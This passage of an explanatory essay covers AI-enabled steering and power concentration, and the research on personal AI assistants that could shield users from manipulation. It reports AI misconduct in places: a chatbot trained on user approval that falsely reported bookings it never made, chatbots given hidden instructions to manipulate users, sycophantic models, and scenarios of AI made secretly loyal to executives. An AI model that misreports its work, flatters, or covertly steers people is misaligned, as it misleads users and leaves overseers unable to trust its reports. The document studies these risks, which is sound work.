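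People also change their behaviour once they know what the operator is looking for. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) describes how the political scientist Eddie Yang used a Chinese social media company's model to score the political sensitivity of 10 million Weibo posts. He found that self-censorship and preference falsification can cripple an AI trained to censor, because the training data no longer reflect what people think. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" because more repression leaves less information to learn from. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past the censors. Newer language models may be able to interpret the puns, but they would still lack data on opinions that nobody expresses.

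Steering without punishment would partly solve this problem, since people who aren't afraid have less reason to hide what they think. The operator would get better data, but fear would no longer keep people from being the first to protest.

People who discover that an operator is steering them may stop believing anything it tells them. Hadshar's interviewer thinks most people already expect an AI company's chatbot to be biased about the company. Hadshar answers that people also learned to believe much of what they read on the internet, and that events may soon move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. People might abandon the systems if the bias were blatant, so she worries more about a bias mild enough that they keep using them.

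Distrust may not hurt a ruler. A ruler who wants volunteers for a war needs the public's trust, but one who only needs people to stay at home may gain if they also distrust the ruler's critics and each other. Hadshar includes deliberate confusion and distraction among the ways the powerful could stop people from understanding what is happening.

Propaganda can mislead rulers as well. If citizens pretend to be loyal, a ruler who relies on measures of loyalty will underestimate how angry they are. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local officials hide trouble when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance, and that firms selling surveillance systems overstate the systems' reliability. An operator could avoid some of these errors by collecting data directly and measuring what people do instead of what they say. But AI advisers can also tell rulers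 what they want to hear. In the experiment described earlier, a chatbot trained on users' approval learned to report bookings it had failed to make. An adviser trained on a dictator's approval might similarly learn to report victories that never happened.

Hardship is difficult to hide from the people who suffer it. During China's "zero covid" policy, a health app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, after nearly three years of restrictions, protests broke out in several cities. Many people held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without words that could be censored. On December 7, the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained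 some of the protesters.

People under lockdown knew that their neighbours were locked in too, so they could guess that others were angry without seeing it in a feed. A failed harvest or a lost war would have the same effect. The operator could still blame foreigners or bad luck, or persuade people that any other government would have done worse. If AI made a country rich enough, the operator could also compensate people for their losses. This might keep the operator in control during a recession, but money would help less if a war had killed people's children.

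When steering fails, the ruler's survival may depend on force. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to find women who broke the law on covering their hair, but many women continued to break it. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died. Iran shows that a government can have advanced surveillance and still face a mass revolt, but it doesn't test how long steering alone could last, because the government had never relied mainly on steering.

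No government has tried to rule without police or an army. The closest case is a technology company, which cannot jail anyone but has kept billions of users for many years. However, those users mostly want the service, and courts backed by the state protect the company's property. A government that people already tolerate might stay in power for a long time by steering alone, but it is much harder to see how it could survive a disaster that turned most people against it.

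### How researchers rank the routes to power

Researchers who study extreme power concentration mostly treat steering as an aid to other routes to power. The 80,000 Hours profile expresses doubt that steering would be enough on its own. It reports that the experts consulted disagree about whether seizures of power, economic forces or damage to people's understanding matters most. *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses on seizures of power. In one scenario, a leader trains military AI to obey him personally. In another, a company's executives make the AI systems they sell secretly loyal to themselves.

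Hadshar helped write that work too, but says in the interview that it is right to be "really uncertain" about the ranking. Some people she has talked to find seizures of power far-fetched, and others are confident they are the most important part of the problem. She expects a combination, perhaps with a seizure of power at the end of a long process that has already changed society. She also thinks steering matters more if AI develops slowly, because it takes time to turn influence over information into power. If she had to work on one area, she would choose protecting people's ability to understand events, because this would help against every route, not because steering is the most likely one.

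*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* explains why the routes are hard to rank separately. Laws, elections, rival armies and fortunes, and people's access to the truth all limit power, and losing any of them makes the others easier to remove. Voters who don't know that a president is buying the courts cannot vote to stop it, and a president who controls the courts can close the newspapers.

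The funder Longview Philanthropy is also unsure. It thinks AI could enable hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme concentration of power within five years, but admits it lacks detailed forecasts of how this would happen. It lists persuasion alongside cyberattacks, military research and legal strategy among the abilities that could give a small group an advantage.

In MIT's survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged how severe 24 kinds of AI risk could become by 2030. Power centralisation was among the five most severe, as were weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave power centralisation more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" was a separate category and did not make the top five. False information did, but it was defined as errors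 that AI systems spread inadvertently. This ranking fits the view that steering is the lesser danger, but it is weak evidence because the experts were not asked how power would become concentrated, and the power centralisation category also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

### Is shaped approval consent?

Suppose the town council uses its travel app over ten years to make residents fond of the council. The app shows Maria every repaired road and none of the cancelled bus routes, and she comes to sincerely support the mayor. Nobody has threatened her, and if asked, she would say she consents to how the council runs the town.

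There are good reasons to take her at her word. Parents, schools and advertisers have influenced everyone's preferences, so if outside influence were enough to invalidate consent, no government would ever have had the consent of its people. Dismissing a contented majority's approval as manufactured is also dangerous, because anyone who wants to overrule the voters can use the same argument.

But approval that the ruler produced is poor evidence of consent. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that the most insidious kind of power prevents people from having grievances by shaping what they want, so people may be dominated even if they don't complain. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that power produced the acceptance. His principle would cover a government that jails its critics and then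 cites its popularity. It covers Maria's council only if we extend it to power that works without coercion.

One test is whether Maria would still support the council if she learned how the app had chosen her news. If she would be furious, her support depended on her not knowing. She might instead shrug and say that the roads really are better, which would mean her support had some other basis. But a thorough operator could also shape her to approve of the shaping, for example by teaching her that a good council protects its residents from depressing news.

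For that reason, it helps to look at Maria's circumstances as well as her reactions: whether critics of the council could reach her, whether she could check what they said, and whether she could vote for someone else without losing anything. Her approval means more if she has heard the case against the mayor and rejected it. Few people fully have all of these opportunities, so consent is a matter of degree, and voters in a democracy with a slanted press have given less of it than they think.

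Kunievsky's model works the same way for an elite that wants to help everyone as for one that wants to enrich itself, and a kind council that hid its failures would still have prevented Maria from judging it. How much this matters depends on why consent is valuable. If its purpose is to protect people from bad rulers, a well-treated population has lost a safeguard but may not have been harmed yet. 80,000 Hours notes that on some philosophical views political power is valuable in itself. On those views, Maria has already lost something important, even if the council never treats her badly and she never misses it.

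## Can a personal AI help someone resist manipulation?

Maria's approval of the council would mean more if she could check the information she got from its travel app, but she has little time, and the council knows far more about the town than she does. A personal AI could do some of the checking for her. Whether it would act in her interest depends on who controls it, but this section assumes that it would.

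### What the tool would do

A protective assistant could help Maria in six ways:

- It could filter what reaches her, for example by moving posts that try to enrage people to the bottom of her feed.
- It could check claims. If the app announces that the car parks are full, the assistant could look up the parking data.
- It could flag manipulative techniques, such as flattery or false urgency.
- It could give her the strongest opposing case, so that she hears the best argument against closing a road before she supports the closure.
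- It could deal with other people's AI, by haggling with a car dealer's sales agent or answering the tax office's chatbot.
- It could remind her of her own goals. If she has said that she wants to get out of debt, it could mention this when a shop offers her a loan.

Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT and Stanford, calls such a tool a "loyal agent". In Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025), he describes it as "something that you own", which uses your data without sharing it. It could run on a phone or laptop and help its owner with government benefits, healthcare or shopping. The Secure Talk Podcast's discussion of his book *Shared Wisdom* compares loyal agents to doctors and lawyers, because the law would require the agents to serve the user's interests.

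Other proposals focus on different tasks. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes an agent that books travel or buys goods and resists hidden kickbacks from sellers. Schneier on Security's *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025) considers agents that negotiate a bank loan or face an AI recruiter in a first job interview. The bank or employer would want proof that the applicant's data are complete and accurate, while the applicant would want to control who sees which parts. *Guardian Angels*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes a model that imitates its user's values and protects the user against increasingly powerful AI. Chollet's remedy, in which users choose what their feed maximises, would cover the filtering and some of the reminders.

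Nobody has tested an assistant that does all of this, but researchers have tested several of the parts.

### Checking claims

The best evidence comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue them out of it, and the rest discussed something neutral. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

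In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second, 12.3 points more. Both amount to a drop of about 20%. More than a quarter of the people treated in the first experiment ended up below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not detectably shrunk when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

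These effects lasted better than those of most political persuasion, although the debater experiments followed people for much longer. This may be because a belief about who shot a president depends more on facts than an opinion about housing policy does.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested why the conversations work by removing one possible cause at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The conversations worked about as well when the researchers told people the AI would try to change their minds, called the exchange a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the whole conversation with a single message that answered the person's reasons. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence and argument greatly weakened the effect. Trust in a supposedly neutral machine does not seem to explain the effect either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025),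 in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method works even when people think the AI is a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that it works even though people know they are talking to an AI.

This suggests a personal AI could help by supplying relevant evidence in one message, without charm or long conversations. But the participants had agreed to have a belief examined. Maria would have to ask for a check or let the assistant interrupt her.

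A checker can also do harm when it is wrong or unsure. In 2024 Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 people political news headlines, some with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines, yet on average its verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it said it was unsure about a false headline, people believed it more, perhaps because they expected a checker to object to anything false. Fact-checks written by humans did help. Models have improved greatly since then, and many can now search the web, so the error rate is out of date. But newer models still make mistakes, and the experiment suggests that users may misread an honest statement of uncertainty.

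### When the checker argues for something false

The ability that lets AI correct false beliefs also lets it promote them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with an AI, which argued against the theory with some of them and for it with others. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points in the first group and raised it by 13.6 in the second. The ordinary version had almost the same effects.

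People liked the misleading AI better. They rated its arguments as stronger, its information as newer and its manner as more collaborative, and they considered it no more biased than the truthful AI. Maria therefore could not judge from her impression of an assistant whether it was informing or deceiving her.

Two safeguards worked. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, while its power to debunk them barely changed. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote them. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, this correction lowered belief in the conspiracies by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started.

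That correction resembles what a personal AI would do after its user had talked to a manipulative chatbot. The personal AI would have a harder task, however, because the experimenters knew which claims were false and participants had no reason to doubt the experimenters' confession. A personal AI would have to work out for itself that the other AI had lied, and its user might believe the other AI instead.

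### The strongest opposing case

If Maria had an assistant that presented the other side, she would not have to rely on a single verdict. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024. Two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a story that they had read but a human judge could not see. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the questions had correct answers, and the debaters could quote the story as proof. A dispute about whether to close a road also involves values, so it is harder to say what a right answer would be.

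People seldom ask for the other side of an argument. In an experiment with a manipulative chatbot, described below, only 5.5% of participants' messages asked for a more balanced view or for alternatives, even after warnings. If an assistant waited for Maria to ask for the opposing case, it would probably rarely give it.

### Filtering, bargaining and reminders

Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension worked much like a personal filter. It moved hostile posts down people's X feeds, which slightly warmed their feelings towards the other party. Most participants noticed no difference. A filter this discreet would be pleasant to use, but a user could hardly tell if it started hiding the wrong things.

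Bargaining has had less testing with real people. In 2025 Shenzhe Zhu, Pentland and colleagues had AI models negotiate purchases with one another in simulated consumer markets. Some models got much better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. An agent that is loyal to Maria but bad at bargaining could therefore lose her money while she assumes it is protecting her.

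Most of the evidence on reminders predates modern AI. In field experiments in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines, Dean Karlan and colleagues found that bank customers saved more when they received reminders. Those customers had already chosen to save and nobody was trying to talk them out of it, so a reminder might do less against a skilled salesperson.

### Warnings and advance teaching

Teaching people about manipulation in advance is a long-standing practice. Psychologists call it inoculation because it exposes people to a weak dose of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation makes people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. It also cites five experiments in which training against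 emotional manipulation helped people spot the technique, but helped them judge what was true only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence concerns posts and headlines, which cannot adapt when someone resists.

A few sentences of warning can help people resist persuasion by an AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with AI models that tried to change their views. Before the conversation, some participants read that AI models can sound confident without being accurate, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. That was only around 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations did not move people very far. Also telling people which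 side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. General trust in AI fell by less than a point, too little to distinguish from zero.

A warning that made people ignore everything would also protect them from manipulation, but they would miss good evidence. There is some evidence that people are more discriminating. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds did not make its arguments against conspiracy theories less persuasive. But that message did not suggest that the AI might be selective or manipulative, and no experiment has yet tested the same warning on both honest and dishonest AI persuasion. Participants in the political experiments also read the warning just before they talked to the AI, so nobody knows whether it would still help after they had seen it many times.

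Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared teaching people about manipulation in advance with warning them as it happened. Their 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to try manipulative tactics at set points. For example, it might describe one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence, even though the first cost more and had worse reviews. In some groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected a tactic.

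| Protection | How often people followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
| Lesson beforehand, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that the user can dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that the user must answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning had a statistically significant effect. In that group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of people without protection. But each group had just 30 members, so the lessons may well have had an effect that the study was too small to detect.

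Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the manipulative ones. The dismissible warning changed what people chose without making them noticeably more aware of manipulation. Recognising a technique and resisting it seem to be partly separate abilities, so a quiz about manipulation would be a poor test of whether a tool protects people.

Labels can also fail. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an earlier shopping experiment in which an AI steered participants toward sponsored products. Fewer than a quarter noticed, and marking the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the steering.

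### Naming the trick as it happens

A more detailed warning produced a larger effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After its third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each reply that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and these participants could click to see the suspicious phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. They moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points moved by people without this help.

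The researchers took the tags from notes they made the chatbot write about its tactic before each reply, which no real assistant would have. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. The 78% therefore shows what might be possible with a nearly perfect detector. It is also unclear how much the detail helped, since no group saw only the opening notice, and Orchinik and Rand roughly halved persuasion with a short warning and no detector.

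The tags lowered trust in the manipulative chatbot, as they should have. On a seven-point scale, belief in its good intentions averaged 5.0 without the tags and 3.5 with them. Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups by the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the manipulation, but people who had seen the tags lost more of their belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind. Even accurate warnings about one manipulative chatbot may therefore reduce trust in well-intentioned ones.

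### Setting one AI against another

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a real personal AI. Its helper, called a warden, read the user's conversation with another AI as it happened and could privately advise the user, but it could not block anything or see the other AI's instructions. The 120 participants each made four decisions with the help of an AI agent: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a company's board, and whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. In two of the four, chosen at random, the agent had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to choose an investment with a high fee for the broker.

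The manipulative agent got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was largest for investments, at 45 percentage points. The 19-point reduction for hiring was the smallest and could be due to chance. Perhaps a bad argument about fees is easier to expose than a slanted comparison of two job candidates.

The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. Wachowiak and colleagues varied this gap in capability in simulations with AI models in place of people. Manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the manipulator. This suggests that a person would not need the best available model for protection, perhaps because manipulation is easier to detect than to devise. But the simulated users often decided differently from the real ones,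 so the exact percentages may not apply to people.

The manipulators could not see the warden's advice and had no reason to outwit the warden. An operator that knew many of its targets used a warden could practise against copies of it until it found arguments the warden did not flag, but the trial did not test this.

The warden also gave bad advice about honest agents. When the agent was honest, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often if they had a warden. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Some of the other losses were less serious. People who refused the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to upload the necessary files instead, which may have been the wiser choice.

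### False alarms

Manipulation was common in these experiments, but most messages people receive are probably honest. Suppose Maria gets 1,000 messages, 20 of them manipulative. Her assistant catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the other 980.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

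The share of warnings that are right is

18 / (18 + 49) = 27%

Nearly three in four warnings are therefore wrong, although the detector classifies about 95% of all messages correctly. For nine in ten warnings to be correct, a detector that still caught 18 manipulative messages could wrongly flag only two honest messages, or about 0.2% of them.

Real detectors perform considerably worse than this. In the trial with the barking dog, people who could dismiss the warnings saw 28 messages, 10 of them meant to be manipulative. The detector caught nearly nine of the 10 and wrongly flagged about four of the other 18. About two-thirds of its warnings were therefore right, but only because so many of the messages were manipulative. If it performed equally well on Maria's 1,000 messages, it would wrongly flag about 220 of them, and only 7% of its warnings would be right. The trouble Smith's team had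 with their own labels shows that some false alarms are really disagreements about what counts as manipulation, but Maria would find them just as annoying.

The same arithmetic applies to decisions. For every 100 manipulative conversations, the warden prevented 35 bad outcomes, and for every 100 honest ones it lost 8.6 good outcomes. If p is the share of conversations that are manipulative, the gains and losses balance when

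35p = 8.6(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.20

This warden would do more harm than good if fewer than a fifth of Maria's conversations were manipulative and every mistake were equally harmful. If 2% were manipulative, it would prevent 7 bad outcomes per 1,000 conversations, but also about 84 good ones. A manipulated decision would then have to harm her 12 times as much as a needlessly cautious one for the warden to be worth having. The 8.6 figure is a rough estimate from a small study, but it would have to be much lower to reverse this result.

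False alarms can damage trust in two ways. Maria may stop believing the assistant and dismiss its warnings unread, including the 18 that are right. In computer security studies, people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them, although varying the warnings' appearance slowed this decline. Or she may believe the assistant too readily and become suspicious of a doctor, a friend or an honest newspaper. That suspicion would help an operator that wanted people to distrust its critics.

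Using the tool only where manipulation is likely would help. If 200 of 1,000 sales calls are manipulative, a detector with the error rates in the table catches 180 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, so 82% of its warnings are right. Maria's assistant would therefore be much more reliable if it monitored sellers, brokers and campaigners but not her family. She could also have it warn her only before a costly or irreversible step, such as signing a contract. Limiting the tool in these ways works less well against a trusted service that steers people only occasionally, as Velez and colleagues' covert assistant did.

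### Flattery and attachment

An assistant that protects people must sometimes tell them things they do not want to hear, but companies have commercial reasons to build assistants that please. Researchers call an AI's tendency to agree with and praise its users sycophancy. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, a flattering AI made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. Participants also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. In the trial with the barking dog, people followed flattery more often than any other tactic, 77% of the time, and flagged it only 4% of the time.

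Anthropic has looked for such problems in real conversations with its assistant, Claude. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million of these conversations. They looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user by distorting their view of reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. Claude sometimes confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and sometimes wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were much more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. The potential for disempowerment also increased over the period studied.

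The researchers could not observe what happened to users after the conversations, so these figures estimate risk rather than actual harm. Even so, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100,000 conversations in every 100 million. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A company that trained a personal AI on its users' approval could therefore unintentionally make it worse at protecting them, as happened with the chatbot that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated users.

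People can also become attached to an assistant without benefiting much from it. The AI Security Institute had about 2,000 adults talk with AI models for four weeks, and varied how strongly the models sought a relationship with the user. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that people came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less, a pattern it compares to addiction. Models that sought a relationship moderately created the strongest attachment, so designers could not avoid the problem just by ruling out the most clinging behaviour.

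Someone who is attached to an assistant may find it harder to question or replace it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, argues that relationships with assistants should preserve people's autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. A protective AI could reduce this risk by leaving out features that encourage attachment. To check whether the car parks are full, it does not need a name, a personality or memories of Maria's childhood.

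### Better decisions or better judgement?

Most of these trials measured what people decided while they had help, so they don't show whether people judge any better once the tool is gone.

In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. Participants' accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% after they discussed the items with an AI, but was back at 60% when they judged new items without it.

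*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers, followed 67 people for a month. Discussion with GPT-4o improved accuracy by 21% on average. But on new items that people judged alone just after these discussions, accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, and the decline was greatest for fake items. The evidence that AI help erodes skill is mixed, because participants also judged some items alone before each discussion, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly. Everyone in the study used the AI, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. Both studies do show that people failed to learn a skill from an AI that had argued them into the right answers.

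Even the immediate gains may be overstated. Before the month-long study, the researchers dropped the 6 of 55 news items that their system had misjudged. In daily life, an assistant with that error rate would argue its user into the wrong answer about one time in nine.

Experts can lose skill too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where experienced doctors, who did bowel examinations every week, had begun using AI to find growths. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop.

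The conspiracy conversations had a more lasting benefit. Participants still doubted their theory two months later without any help, and their belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points, although the conversation had covered only one theory. This improvement in their beliefs is worthwhile, but the study did not test whether they had become better at judging a new theory on their own.

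An assistant could try to teach people to resist manipulation as well as protect them from it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned from an AI's recommendations only if they thought them through, and in which questions improved people's judgement more than explanations did. So an assistant might ask Maria who gains if she believes a message, and only then give its own view. But in their own trial, warnings that required a written answer did not significantly reduce manipulation, and the best result came from a warning that people could dismiss with a click. Protecting someone in the moment may take a different kind of help from teaching them, and no trial has measured both over several months.

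How much a loss of skill would matter depends on when Maria has to manage without her assistant. Few people mind that owning a calculator has made them worse at mental arithmetic, but a calculator is almost never wrong, and nobody gains by making it wrong. If Maria stops practising her own judgement, she will be less able to notice when her assistant has made a mistake or has started to serve someone else's interests.

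## Whose side is a personal AI on?

A personal AI has to know Maria well to protect her. It can't judge whether a loan suits her without knowing her debts, or notice that a message plays on her fears without knowing what she is afraid of. Anyone who wanted to steer her would want the same information, and the company that owns the AI usually holds it. Whether the AI protects her therefore depends on its loyalty, meaning how far it serves her when its maker, an advertiser or a government wants something else.

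Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* follows an imaginary user called Layla. Her assistant overhears a family argument and the next day offers to order her favourite food. When she joins a boxing class, it suggests equipment that fits her budget, and she can't tell whether the products are good or just advertised. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes a dilemma in which people who do without an assistant are overwhelmed by complex decisions, while those who use one lose autonomy to whoever controls how their choices appear.

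### Advertising beside the answer and inside it

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults in the US would see them on the free tier and on Go, a paid tier, but not on Plus or Pro. The company promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. Free users can turn the ads off, but OpenAI then gives them fewer messages a day.

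OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then the ads were available in 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, or 83 according to The Information.

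More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so $1 billion a year is only about a dollar per user. Facebook earned about $68 from each American and Canadian user in the last three months of 2023 alone. OpenAI therefore has a lot to gain from making its ads more effective.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI separates ads from answers. One system writes the reply. Another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to read the chat and nominate candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that this second system interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs auctions. If Maria mentions her debts and later asks about cars, the system could use both to select a car loan ad, even if no advertiser has influenced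 the answer above it.

Google is moving the same way. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that in October 2026 Google extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and, in the US, began showing them after follow-up questions. It promised to label the ads clearly. On 5 December, Dergarabedian (2026) reported in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* that the company was preparing ads inside private chats with its assistant, Gemini, to make up for slowing growth in its advertising business.

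Ads are harder to spot when they are part of a chatbot's answer. In 2024 Brian Tang and colleagues tested three versions of a chatbot on 179 people: one without ads, one that worked personalised product recommendations into its replies, and one that did the same but labelled them. People had trouble noticing the ads, and they rated the replies with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they called it manipulative and intrusive. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, who founded Google and built it into the world's largest ad-funded search business, had anticipated the problem in 1998, when they wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

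A company that auctions ads still has a conflict of interest if it keeps them out of its assistant's answers, because it earns more when conversations are long and turn to things people can buy. If it trains the assistant to maximise revenue or time spent, the assistant may learn to encourage such conversations without any advertiser asking for it, just as the simulated video service learned to change a pottery fan's tastes.

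Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined these developments in November 2026. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) finds that language models create no new legal requirements for advertisers but change how the existing ones apply. The regulator is particularly concerned that a system may combine a conversation with other signals to work out something the person never said and would not expect it to infer. For example, a few questions about nausea and vitamins might reveal a pregnancy. The regulator also wants people to be able to recognise an ad and understand how their prompts affect which ads they see.

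Data protection law gives Maria limited help, however, because it covers what companies do with information about her. An assistant that recommended its owner's mattresses to everyone would need no personal information. Consumer law might forbid hiding the commercial interest, but someone would first have to show that the recommendation was insincere.

### Owners and governments

Owners may also want to influence what people think of them. In February 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about its instructions and found that one was to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had acted without approval. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, uses this brief censorship of "unflattering mentions" to argue that no clear law stops companies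 from using their chatbots this way. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed another unauthorised change.

Users caught both edits quickly because they were crude. The Next Web (2026) describes a subtler one. Researchers rebuilt the feature that Grok uses to explain posts on X, tested it on posts about abortion, and found that it leaned against abortion rights. They traced the slant to an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". The instruction does not mention abortion, so its writer may not have foreseen the effect, and a user who read it would probably not have guessed it.

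Governments can give such instructions too. China's rules on generative AI, described earlier, govern what public chatbots may say. Radsch notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shapes its model's answers to fit Communist Party policy because the law requires it. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The center belongs to a rival government, but one would expect a difference in this direction under Chinese law.

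The American government has used its buying power instead. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't cover the models the public uses, but a company that wants federal contracts might find it easier to train one model for everybody. Radsch asks whether Trump could demand that AI companies follow his political agenda, as he has demanded of universities and cultural institutions.

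A state can also influence a foreign company's model without giving the company any orders. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state propaganda in public collections of Chinese text used to train language models. When they trained an open model on more of it, the model gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also answered such questions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Press censorship leaves less criticism of the government for a model to learn from, so even an honest developer may build an assistant biased in that government's favour.

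### Loyalties hidden in training

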